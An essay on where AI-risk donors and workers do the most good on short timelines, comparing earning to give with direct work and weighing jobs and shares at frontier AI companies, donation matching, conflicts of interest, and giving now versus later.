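| The extra work would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar | Pay for work that probably wouldn't happen otherwise |
| The group has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't check every few months | Let the group expand before Coefficient looks again |
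| The group is in Coefficient's queue, but no one has time to investigate | Let the group expand before its turn comes |

He added that Alexander's information might sometimes be out of date, because a group may have just won a large grant that few people know about. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

Muehlhauser said that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients were groups Coefficient already liked, and that in some cases he had private information that made him more pessimistic. He added that his new hires would mostly work on strategy and on creating new organisations, while the fund mostly responds to applications. This answers much of Alexander's dilemma. Choosing among well-known groups can be fairly easy even if building new ones is hard, so the fund can do good work even if Coefficient has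 too few staff.

It doesn't fully explain the last two rows of the table, though. If a group that Coefficient already trusts is waiting only because nobody has time to review it, Coefficient could give it more money after a much shorter review. Some of those quick grants would be mistakes, but leaving the money unspent delays useful work, which is a serious loss on a short timeline. One commenter had the impression that funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. So the shortage depends partly on how careful funders choose to be.

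### What does an extra dollar do?

If Muehlhauser is right, a dollar given to Coefficient's general pool does very little for now, because the pool already holds more than its staff can place. A dollar given directly to a group in Coefficient's queue does more. If a donor gives the group $10,000 that Coefficient would have supplied a year later, getting the money a year early is worth $2,500 at h = 25% and $1,000 at h = 10%, while the $10,000 Coefficient saves mostly adds to the money it can't yet place. The gift keeps its full value only if the group can use it on top of Coefficient's grant, or if Coefficient would never have funded the group.

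If Alexander is right, her money is worth much more, because good organisations could use it today and she doesn't need to wait for anybody to hire more grantmakers. But his five examples add up to only $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI this year. Coefficient could fill gaps of that size with a modest change in policy, and a few dozen rich Anthropic employees could fill them next summer. There are surely more than five such groups, but a donor who plans to give in 2029 can't assume that today's gaps will still be open.

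The two views are more compatible than they appear in the exchange. Coefficient probably has more money than it can spend at the standard it has set, while groups that fall below that standard, outside its interests or far down its queue can probably still use more. In both cases the donor does best by choosing the recipient herself, because her judgement is scarcer than her money.

A donor should also be careful about taking up grantmakers' time. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in a working year of about 2,000 hours moves $15,000 an hour, so a donor who asks for an hour of advice on where to give $10,000 may delay more money than she donates.

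## When is earning to give better than doing the work yourself?

A software engineer who can donate $100,000 a year from her current salary could instead quit, spend 18 months retraining, and then do AI risk work herself. She would have nothing to donate while she retrained, and it might be too late to help by the time she was ready.

To compare the options, she needs to put a dollar value on her direct work, net of its costs. A year of it is worth $150,000 if it does as much good as giving $150,000 to a good group that spends the money straight away. Using the method in 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), she would start with the extra good the organisation does because it made the hire, then subtract the salary, the time managers spend on hiring and supervision, and any other costs. If the organisation would otherwise have hired somebody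 else, she would also subtract what that person would have added.

### The break-even calculation

Let h again be the chance, each year, that it becomes too late to help. The chance that her help is still useful after 18 months is (1 − h)^1.5. If it is, she can expect as many useful years from that point as she could have expected at the start, because h stays the same. Her direct work therefore only has to make up for the chance that she never gets to start:

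break-even value of direct work = $100,000 / (1 − h)^1.5

That comes to about $117,000 a year at h = 10% and $154,000 at h = 25%. If her direct work would be worth more than this, she should retrain.

I expect most people would guess that short timelines raise the bar, and they do for someone who expects a particular date. If she were certain that it would be too late to help in exactly three years, retraining would take half of her remaining time, and her work would have to be worth $200,000 a year. With two years left, it would have to be worth $400,000 a year.

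The break-even is above $100,000 only because she donates nothing for 18 months. If she can start direct work at once, or can study in the evenings and keep donating until she switches, the break-even is $100,000 for any value of h.

| Her situation | Break-even at h = 10% | Break-even at h = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Stops donating for 18 months to retrain | $117,000 | $154,000 |
| Starts at once, or donates until she starts | $100,000 | $100,000 |
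| Retrains for 18 months, but each donation would have sat unspent for a year | $105,000 | $115,000 |
| Retrains for 18 months, but her donations would only have replaced grants due a year later | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Retrains for 18 months with a 50% chance of a direct job, and otherwise returns to her old one | $134,000 | $208,000 |

The answer depends most on what the donations would pay for. If large funders already have more money than they can place, a donation that only brings one of their grants forward by a year keeps 10% or 25% of its value, and almost any competent direct work would do more good. Someone who plans to earn to give should therefore work hard to find groups that large funders won't support. Otherwise, she may do more good in a fairly ordinary job at a nonprofit.

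The figures scale with the donation. For someone who can give $30,000 a year, direct work needs to be worth only $35,000 or $46,000 to justify the same 18 months of retraining. Far more people can give $30,000 a year than $100,000.

### Who would otherwise take the job?

If an engineer who earns to give leaves her job, her employer will probably replace her with someone who donates much less, so nearly all her donations are money that charities would not otherwise get. But if she takes a job at a safety organisation, her impact there is only the difference between what she achieves and what the second-choice candidate would have achieved in the same job.

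That difference can be large even when the two candidates are similar. 80,000 Hours gives an example with made-up numbers, in which each new hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time per year. One candidate would produce $150,000 of value and another $110,000. After subtracting the cost of the manager's time, they add $50,000 and $10,000. The first candidate produces 36% more than the second but adds five times as much.

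Subtracting what the runner-up would have done in the job can also underestimate the engineer's contribution, because he may do safety work elsewhere. If he takes a similar job at another safety group that couldn't otherwise have filled it, the field gains a worker, but if he goes back to writing advertising software, it has only swapped one worker for another. The engineer usually can't find out which will happen, but she can ask whether the organisation had another candidate it was happy to hire. If it would have left the post empty, there is nothing to subtract.

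### What have organisations said a hire is worth?

Several surveys have asked leaders in effective altruism how much money they would trade for a hire. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), the median answer for keeping a junior hire for three years was $250,000, and some organisations gave figures above $10 million for a senior hire. In 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey*, organisations were usually willing to give up several hundred thousand dollars to get the right junior person three years earlier, and over a million for the right senior person.

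These answers are hard to use. The 2018 question asked about losing a recent hire who then couldn't work for anyone for three years. Someone the organisation has found, trained and learned to trust is worth more to it than a new applicant whose application looks equally good. 80,000 Hours also thought that most respondents had answered intuitively after a couple of minutes. A manager can easily picture losing a colleague, but she needs longer to think of everything she could do with the money, or with the time she would no longer spend managing him.

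An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants will ask for an enormous sum to give up an employee, because it has little use for more money. This is a good reason not to donate to that organisation, but someone earning to give can donate to a different one. 80,000 Hours recommended against relying on such figures when choosing a career.

A newer survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, had better questions. It asked 25 people attending a meeting of effective altruism leaders about a typical hiring round, including how much they would need to be paid to accept their second-choice candidate.

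| What the money would make up for (mean answers) | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The community losing the chance to gain a similar person for life | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The questions about a hiring round didn't specify how long the hire would stay. If we assume three years, getting the first choice instead of the second is worth about $30,000 a year for a junior post and $152,000 for a senior one. Filling a post that would otherwise stay empty is worth $91,000 a year for a junior post and $483,000 for a senior one.

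On these figures, our engineer shouldn't give up $100,000 a year in donations for a junior post, even one that would otherwise stay empty. A senior post with a good runner-up is worth retraining for at h = 10% and almost exactly break-even at h = 25%. A senior post that nobody else can fill is worth far more than her donations.

The lifetime figures are the least useful on a short timeline. The typical respondent thought a hire's lifetime value to the community was about five times their value to the organisation hiring them, presumably because people go on to other useful jobs. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years can't count on most of those later jobs.

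All these numbers are shaky. They are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and some found these questions too difficult. It also isn't clear whether they had subtracted the cost of employing someone. Rethink Priorities notes that the median value of a junior second choice, $95,000, may be about what a hire costs, which suggests respondents hadn't. In that case, the figures for empty posts are too high.

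Most respondents ran organisations that build the effective altruism community, and the survey's organisers had chosen them with a focus on branding and funding decisions. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of AI risk organisations in 2026. The field has much more money now, so organisations would probably want more in donations to give up a good senior hire. I'm less sure about junior hires, since AI can now do a lot of what they used to do.

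For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which seems to date from 2024, a blogger asked readers with experience in alignment to compare various goods, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. Answers varied widely, but the median respondent thought that one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS was worth as much in total, not per year, as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. At that rate, the engineer's donations are worth four-fifths of a new researcher every year, so she could hardly do better by becoming a researcher herself.

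But somebody still has to pay the new researcher's salary and find them a mentor. The blogger warned that the answers varied widely and were only a very rough starting point. The answers are also about one-sixteenth of the 2024 leaders' figure for a junior person joining the community. Part of the gap is because one number is a median and the other a mean, but informed people disagree so much that the engineer shouldn't base her career choice on either number.

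She would learn more from asking the organisations she might join than from any average, because their answers would be about her and a specific job. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* suggests asking whether they would rather have, for example, $30,000 a year from her or have her on staff with no donation. She should also ask what they would do with the money, and whether they know of another group that needs it more.

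### Reasons to keep the paid job

80,000 Hours doesn't think earning to give is typically the best way to have an impact, but it thinks many people should consider it. It recommends it most to people who suit a well-paid job and have no equally good option for direct work, or who want to support an area that needs money more than people. It recommends earning to give only in jobs that are morally neutral or better.

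One of the main arguments for earning to give is flexibility. Donors can change causes in a day, while someone who spends ten years becoming an expert in one approach is stuck if that approach turns out to be bad. On a short timeline, flexibility matters less because priorities have less time to change, but speed matters more. A donation can reach a research group within a month, and Benjamin Todd said in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that there is a lot people can do with money "especially in these few years".

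Todd gave the example of METR, which told him it had about 30 amazing projects but only enough staff to do one or two of them in the next quarter. More money would let it pay for computing power and compete for technical staff who could earn very high salaries at AI companies. He added that METR is far from the best place to donate.

But if METR would hire our engineer, it would probably rather have her than her $100,000, which might cover less than half the salary of an equally good engineer who insisted on market pay. The donation makes more sense for someone METR wouldn't hire.

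Many people are in that position. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2019 that any one application to an effective altruism organisation had a less than 10% chance of success, and sometimes well under. People can apply to many jobs, so their overall chances are better, but Todd said in May that many AI safety jobs still have a lot of applicants per place. If the engineer has only a 20% chance of getting a direct job after retraining, and would otherwise return to her old one, the break-even rises to $186,000 at h = 10% and $370,000 at h = 25%.

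She can avoid most of this cost by applying for jobs before she quits. An unsuccessful application takes a few evenings, while quitting to retrain and then failing to find a job costs her $150,000 in donations. If she applies to ten places and gets no offers, she has learned about her chances and is still donating.

#### What if AI takes the paid job?

The blogger Celeste argued that earning to give should be roughly the default for effective altruists who are neither geniuses nor saints. Nottingham replied in *A rapid response to Celeste re E2G* that a young technology worker in London would have perhaps two to six years before cheaper AI labour replaced her. She would donate less than $100,000–300,000 in that time, and Nottingham thought she could do more good by preparing for the transition or trying to steer it. Other people think that because skilled wages may not last, there is reason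 to earn as much as possible now.

Whether Nottingham is right depends on what happens to direct work. Suppose AI takes the engineer's paid job after four years, but people are still needed for the direct work she would do. Her donations then stop, so the break-even falls to $40,000 at h = 10% and $105,000 at h = 25%. If AI takes over the direct work at the same time, she will have spent 18 of her 48 months retraining, and the break-even rises to $174,000 and $205,000 respectively.

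AI will soon do her programming job, so she shouldn't leave it for a research job that is mostly programming. Nottingham suggests learning skills that complement AI, such as leadership, good judgement and getting people with different interests to cooperate. That seems sensible, but they usually take more than 18 months to learn, though an engineer who already manages a team has a head start.

Wages could also rise before they fall. Todd described an economic model by the research group Epoch AI in which human wages increase tenfold as AI automates more tasks, then crash several years after AI can do every task. If people keep even 1% of tasks, wages in the model never crash. Todd doesn't know which outcome is more likely. These wages are averages, and jobs would differ widely. Software jobs may be among the first to disappear.

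Nottingham also argues that because a few people earn vastly more than everyone else, earning to give only makes sense if you are aiming for a very large sum. I don't think this follows. A $100,000 donation that pays for a researcher does as much good whether or not someone else has $1 billion, unless the billionaire would have paid for the same researcher. That may well happen, but it depends on what large donors will fund rather than on how unequal incomes are.

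Celeste replied that the argument about new donors was convincing, but the rest assumed the singularity was coming soon. She also pointed out that the technology worker's donations could fund careers in AI safety.

### Reasons to leave it

The field is probably shorter on able people than on money, as Coefficient's hiring troubles suggest, and this is the strongest reason to leave an earning-to-give job and do the work yourself. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people who can change career will have a bigger impact by doing so than by donating.

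Organisations that are short of people can still use more money. In the 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities asked how large a one-year grant each organisation could take before its spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was then. The median answer was $5 million, and the total was $86 million. If the engineer's donations are half as useful as they would be in a field short of money, her break-even falls to $59,000 at h = 10% or $77,000 at h = 25%. An inexperienced researcher who needs a lot of supervision could still fall short of this much lower break-even.

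Retraining might also take less than 18 months. Todd says people can get into many of these roles within a few months, even with no background in AI. The standard route he describes is to take a short course, choose a type of work, talk to people at the organisations that do it, and apply for jobs and fellowships while building something to show employers. Many organisations have told 80,000 Hours that they most need operations staff, and people from ordinary businesses often have the right skills.

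For someone who takes three months to follow this route and donates nothing in the meantime, the break-even is $103,000 at h = 10% and $107,000 at h = 25%. At that speed the deadline hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on how good she would be at the job. Todd admits the switch isn't easy, but he is talking about people who succeeded, while people who applied for a year and gave up are less likely to appear in career advice.

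#### Careers that pay later

Earning to give is much weaker on a short timeline if the large salary is still years away. Suppose the engineer could spend four years training for a finance job that would let her donate $300,000 a year. At h = 10%, those future donations are worth as much as donating $197,000 a year from today, so the training is clearly worthwhile. At h = 25%, they are worth only $95,000 a year, and she should keep her current job.

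This assumes that the finance job will last. If AI takes over both jobs after six years, she could make large donations from finance for only two years, and her current job is the better choice at either value of h. A student who starts a long professional degree in 2027 in order to donate in the 2030s is betting that transformative AI will arrive late and that it won't take over her profession.

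*Could this be an unusually good time to earn to give* argues that effective altruists should pursue wealth aggressively in the short term while donating at least 10% of their income, because people who own a lot of assets after AI transforms the economy might be able to save many others from destitution. This plan would mostly help people after the transition and do little to prevent a catastrophe during it. People with a clear path to useful work on alignment or governance have a better alternative.

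### Jeff Kaufman's switch

80,000 Hours uses Jeff Kaufman, who was a software engineer at Google, as its main example of earning to give. In its illustration, he earned $250,000 and gave away half. His donations would have almost covered the salaries of two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each, its comparison figure.

In June 2022, Kaufman left Google to join the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which planned to look for new pandemics by sequencing genetic material in wastewater. This is work on biological risks, not AI, but he faced the same choice between earning to give and doing the work himself. *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (Kaufman, 2022) gives a timeline of the decision.

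Friends got him thinking about it on the last weekend of March. One of them, who worked at 80,000 Hours, followed up by email and suggested biosecurity. In April he asked people in the field for advice, including one at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and in May he read a lot and talked to three groups he might join. He gave notice on 24 May, before choosing between them. His last day at Google was Friday 10 June, and he started his new job the following Monday.

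The whole process took about 11 weeks, and he was employed throughout, so he avoided the cost of retraining. His new work only had to be worth more than the donations he gave up. These were less than his full donations from Google, because he and his wife still give away a significant share of a smaller income. 80,000 Hours reports that the couple now expect most of their impact to come from their work.

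Few people could copy this exactly. Kaufman was a senior engineer who managed a team of four, and he had well-placed friends. He had also known for years that he might want to switch. When he returned to Google in 2017 to earn money to donate, he thought this was probably not the best thing he could do, but he couldn't find anything else that suited him. Earning to give was a good way to wait for a better option, and he took one when it came.

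### What happened to people who quit before FTX collapsed?

Kaufman left partly because effective altruism had substantially more funding, so his donations mattered less. Five months after he changed jobs, the FTX collapse eliminated much of that funding. His other reasons included that he could now see practical ways to tell whether work on pandemics was succeeding, and that the new job was in person in Boston. Those reasons still held after the collapse, and he is still in that job.

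Some of the people who had quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations fared worse. Many more people were now competing for roughly as much money as there had been before the boom, so grantmakers could be choosier. New organisations that would have got a grant in the summer of 2022 might not get one a year later. The donations their founders could have made by staying in their jobs were also now worth more.

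If a crash makes each donated dollar do 50% more good, the $100,000 that our engineer gave up is worth $150,000. To break even, her direct work after 18 months of retraining then has to be worth $176,000 at h = 10% or $231,000 at h = 25%. She may also have no direct work to do if nobody will pay for it.

I still think FTX mostly shows that people who leave paid jobs should be able to go back, not that they should stay. Suppose she can start direct work today, with a 25% chance that her funding disappears after a year. If she can return to her old salary within six months, the break-even rises only from $100,000 to about $101,000 at h = 10% or $103,000 at h = 25%. If she can't return and never finds other useful work, it rises to about $129,000 at h = 10% or $123,000 at h = 25%.

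Kaufman had good reason to think he could return to Google. According to his résumé, he had left once before, in January 2017, to work for the mobile-money company Wave, and was back by September. An engineer who leaves in 2027 can't be nearly as confident. If Nottingham is right about how quickly AI will replace technology workers, her old job might not exist when she needs it.

Before resigning, she should also find out whether the new employer already has the money for her salary, how long it will last, and whether it all comes from one funder. A grant that has arrived is much safer than a pledge that depends on the donor's shares going up. If the only offer depends on a pledge, she could keep donating and start the new job when the money comes.

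## Should the money be earned at an AI company?

The companies that build advanced AI pay better than almost anyone else, so they are an obvious place to earn money to give away. Much of the pay comes as shares, which have risen enormously in value. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. The company listed nine months later at about $1.5 trillion, so a stake worth $100,000 in February was worth nearly $400,000 at the listing, less the dilution from any new shares. Earlier employees did far better, because the company was worth $60 billion when Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* appeared, a twenty-fifth of its value at the listing.

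Someone who joins now is unlikely to see another 25-fold rise, which would make Anthropic worth over $37 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. Anyone with savings can also buy the same shares on the stock market. For a newcomer, the advantages over another well-paid technology job are higher pay and the company's offer to match donations.

### How much does the match add?

Canelakes reports that Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. The match reportedly covers up to half of a longer-serving employee's equity and up to a quarter of a newer employee's.

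| | Longer-serving staff (3 for 1) | Newer staff (1 for 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's pledge | $1 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic's match | $3 million | $1 million |
| Total for charity | $4 million | $2 million |
| Total if the share price halves | $2 million | $1 million |
| Equity needed to have $1 million matched | $2 million | $4 million |

The estimated $53 billion match on all employees' pledges averages 2.3 for 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must get the older rate, which nobody who joins in 2027 will get.

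Most of the match is probably new money for charity. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders ultimately pay for it. Few of them would have given the same sum to AI risk work. If an employee would have donated her $1 million anyway, the pledge adds $3 million on the old terms or $1 million on the new ones.

The calculation is different for someone deciding whether to take the job, because whoever got it instead might also pledge, as about half of Anthropic's staff do. If that person had a 50% chance of making the same $1 million pledge on the new terms, charities would get $1 million on average even if she turned the job down, so she adds only $1 million of the $2 million. The match is worth most to people whose priorities are unusual among their colleagues. If she would give everything to AI risk work and the other person would give a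 tenth, she adds $1.9 million to that work.

Shares that an employee already owns are no reason to stay, because she can donate them after she leaves. She should first check whether leaving affects the donation match.

### Does the work do more harm than the money does good?

The argument that jobs at frontier AI companies fail 80,000 Hours' test, that a paid job should be at least morally neutral, has three premises:

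1. The work speeds up dangerous AI capabilities.
2. If the employee didn't do it, nobody else would do all of it.
3. Her donations don't make up for the harm.

The companies are clearly trying to speed up capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's securities filing that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Anthropic argues in the filing that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

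The usual defence of working at an AI company is that somebody worse, either China or a less scrupulous American company, would otherwise build transformative AI first. Yoshua Bengio rejects this in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), because he thinks no country or company is prepared to build AI safely. A more modest and better defence is that if Anthropic's rivals are only months behind, its staff can bring transformative AI forward by months at most. However, a strong competitor may also make the others work faster.

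How much an employee adds depends on her job. A capabilities researcher makes the models more powerful. Recruiters, accountants and salespeople help too, but the next-best applicant would have matched most of their contribution. To take an invented example, if Anthropic's 5,300 employees together bring the deadline forward by 180 days over the next four years, the average employee's share is 49 minutes.

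Comparing those minutes with donations requires putting a dollar value on them. A day's delay gives everyone doing AI risk work another day, and Coefficient alone plans to spend about $2.7 million a day on AI this year. Governments would get the extra day too, so a day's delay could easily be worth ten times that amount.

| Job | Effect on speed | Share a replacement wouldn't supply | Cost if a day is worth $2.7 million | Cost if a day is worth $27 million |
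|---|---|---|---|---|
| General role | Average | 10% | $9,000 | $93,000 |
| Capabilities research | 10 times average | 50% | $470,000 | $4.7 million |

Suppose Anthropic offers $2 million in shares over four years to the software engineer who currently donates $100,000 a year. If she pledges a quarter of the shares on the new terms, charities get $1 million, which is $600,000 more than she would give in her present job. A general role is much better than her present job at either price. Capabilities research is slightly better at the low price and millions of dollars worse at the high one. Nobody knows the right price to within a factor of ten, so taking the research job for the sake of the donations would be a gamble.

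#### Can donations make up for it?

Some people will object to weighing harms against benefits in this way. A factory owner who poisons one village and buys malaria nets for another has still wronged the first village, however many lives the nets save.

An AI catastrophe would hit the same people whom the donations protect. If the engineer's work raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a billion and her donations lower it by ten in a billion, everyone is safer than if she had done neither, and nobody has been sacrificed for anybody else. This makes moral offsetting easier to defend here than in most other cases.

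It still leaves two problems. One is that the engineer weighs her donations against the harm herself, and she stands to gain a lot of money if she decides the job is justified. Bengio admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he had no shares waiting to vest. The engineer should probably not trust her result unless she estimates that her donations outweigh the harm by a factor of ten.

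An employee also does the work first and may never donate. Even the founders can revoke their pledge, and the philosopher Émile Torres told Transformer that even leading effective altruists have drifted from their values. An employee can remove much of this risk by making a binding pledge before she gets used to being rich.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks it is simply wrong to take part in a reckless project. A doctor shouldn't join a dangerous experiment on unwilling patients to raise money for a hospital, even if the hospital would save more people. On that view, doing capabilities research is wrong at any salary, but it is less clear whether running the company's payroll is wrong too.

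### Should safety staff leave too?

Safety researchers at the companies can justify their jobs by the work as well as the pay. In a letter published on 8 October 2026, Bengio asks them to leave anyway. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because they can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

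Bengio also offers researchers another place to work. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work, but he writes that it lacks time and people. He is therefore recruiting as well as arguing. Still, if LawZero has money and needs researchers, a researcher at a frontier company would help it more by joining than by staying and donating.

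Nobody at the companies seems to have published a direct reply. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the dilemma a reply would have to address. Many of Joe Benton's former colleagues feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

The worry about being replaced is a good reason to stay in a job only if being conscientious there changes what the company does. That reason might apply to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was leaving the grantmaker to help design Claude's character and constitution, a document that outsiders can criticise but can't write. It applies much less to someone tuning a training run, whose scruples don't affect the result.

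Other safety work can be done outside AI companies. Benton left for METR because he doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what the companies are building. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. Whether he can do more at METR than inside a company depends on how much access the companies give METR, and they could reduce it.

Resigning can also have an effect that hiring a replacement doesn't undo. Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. When he quit Anthropic, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a note reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Others had quit with similar warnings before. This time, key people still at Anthropic publicly agreed,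 according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). They evidently didn't have to leave to speak, although it took a resignation to prompt them. Later resignations will presumably get less attention than early ones.

Bengio's request also makes more sense for a group than for one person. A company can replace one good researcher fairly easily but would struggle to replace two hundred in the same month, so the argument that somebody else would do the work gets weaker as more people accept his request. An employee who thinks others would follow her has more reason to leave than the table above suggests.

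### Will donors at AI companies fund their critics?

Even if the money does good, it may be spread unevenly across causes. In a comment on Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), David Manheim asked which causes the new donors would be more or less likely to fund.

Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient, says evaluators, alignment researchers and pragmatic policy groups are likely to be well funded, while PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both want to halt frontier development, are unlikely to get much. It quotes a forum user who predicts that donors will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has argued for approaches that get companies to reduce risk without slowing down, which his critics call motivated reasoning.

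Employees of AI companies would underfund the case for stopping even if self-interest didn't influence them, because people who think nobody should build frontier AI mostly don't apply for jobs building it.

The match also makes employees less likely to fund lobbying, even if they would be happy to see their own company regulated. It appears to cover only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, so an employee with $1 million of stock can send $2 million or $4 million to a research charity, depending on the match rate, but only $1 million to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies freely. She would prefer the 501(c)(4) only if she thought it did more than two or four times as much good per dollar.

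So far the record doesn't fit the simplest version of the worry. Public First Action, which received $40 million from Anthropic, backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. By March, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 of their own money to the campaigns of four such politicians, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California. But supporting safeguards that Anthropic can accept is very different from funding efforts to shut it down, and there is no public sign that the company has funded such efforts.

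Other gifts have nothing to do with AI risk. The first $500,000 of Anthropic's money for Bay Area nonprofits went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a toy programme and the charity GLIDE. Pollard reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. Most employees can't give away most of their shares until spring, so their giving in 2027 will be a much better test.

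Recipients may change their behaviour as well. The forum post *incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that charities could become dishonest or disingenuous to win over Anthropic's staff. Even a charity that doesn't lie might postpone a critical report until after the fundraising season.

The problem is sharpest for groups that check the companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, yet Karnofsky expects that its employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review it. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. As of March, the AI safety groups FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy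 on gifts from AI companies' employees.

A donor with an AI company salary can reduce her own bias fairly easily. She could let someone with no stake in the industry choose where part of the money goes, or set aside a fixed share for groups that criticise her employer. If she can't bring herself to do either, her job may be biasing her other donations.

### Is buying shares any different?

A donor who invests in AI companies and gives away the gains faces the same question as the employee. In Manifold Markets' proposal, an Anthropic employee, Alice, wants the training programme MATS to have $100,000 immediately, while the company is still private. She puts in $25,000 of stock, which the old match raises to $100,000. Dave, who earns $200,000 a year to donate, supplies the cash and takes over the financial interest in the shares, so he profits from Anthropic's growth without ever having worked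 there.

Whether his money speeds up capabilities depends mainly on who gets it. In this swap it goes to MATS. If he bought shares on the stock market, the money would go to the seller, and the company would benefit only through a very slightly higher share price. Buying newly issued shares does fund the company, but by Mowshowitz's count Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand before it listed, so another $10,000 would hardly have mattered. An early investor in a company that was short of cash had a much larger effect, closer to that of a capabilities researcher.

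For most small investors, then, the direct harm is probably tiny, but the bias is a bigger problem. If a charitable fund keeps half its money in Anthropic shares and new regulation halves their price, the fund loses a quarter of its budget. A fund that pays for campaigns for such regulation would therefore lose money when they succeed.

Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested in Anthropic early, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally. That removes the motive of personal gain, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has publicly accused Coefficient, which the couple fund, of turning her group down because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may have rejected PauseAI US on the merits, but outsiders can't easily tell. As long as the money behind a grantmaker grows or shrinks with an AI company's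 value, even its honest rejections will look suspicious.

Investors who hope to do good by voting for more caution would have very little say at Anthropic, because its seven founders will together control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a special share. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how the special share is voted. Even charities that own shares might not be the ones voting them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

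## Should donors give now or save for later?

A donor who invests $10,000 this year will usually have more to give next year, and may know more about where to give it. But next year may be too late. If g is the investment's yearly return and h is again the chance, each year, that it becomes too late to help, waiting a year is better only if

(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1

Waiting is better only if the investment returns more than 11% a year at h = 10%, or more than 33% at h = 25%. Shares typically return about 5% a year after inflation over the long run. At that return, waiting three years reduces the gift's value by 16% at h = 10% and by 51% at h = 25%. Waiting is better only for someone who accepts the survey experts' estimate of 2%.

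That would settle the question if AI investments earned ordinary returns and a dollar did as much good in 2030 as it does now. People who want to save expect far higher returns, and some also think a dollar will do more good later.

### Why did an early model suggest only 5% a year?

Michael Dickens built one of the first models of this choice in his 2021 essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* The model treats everyone who funds AI safety as a single donor with a fixed pot of money. Once a decade, the donor decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If the donor has funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly, and if not, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough.

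The donor isn't simply trying to prevent extinction. Dickens assumes that money left over after a friendly AGI arrives can still do good, equal to the logarithm of the amount. Extinction scores zero. The donor therefore picks the spending plan with the highest average value of

log(money left when AGI arrives), counted only if humanity survives

| Median date for AGI | Best spending rate in the model |
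|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | At most 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Even 5% a year seems low for someone who expects AGI within a decade, partly because of how Dickens reports the results. He treats 30% a decade as 3% a year, so 5% a year means spending roughly half the money in ten years.

The donor keeps the other half for two reasons. First, a ten-year median leaves a 50% chance that AGI takes longer than a decade, and the research will still need funding then. Second, leftover money has some value. An earlier draft gave it none, and the donor spent much more each decade, sometimes all the money at once. A ten-year median is equivalent to an h of only about 7%, so Dickens's "very short timeline" is longer than either of the ones used here.

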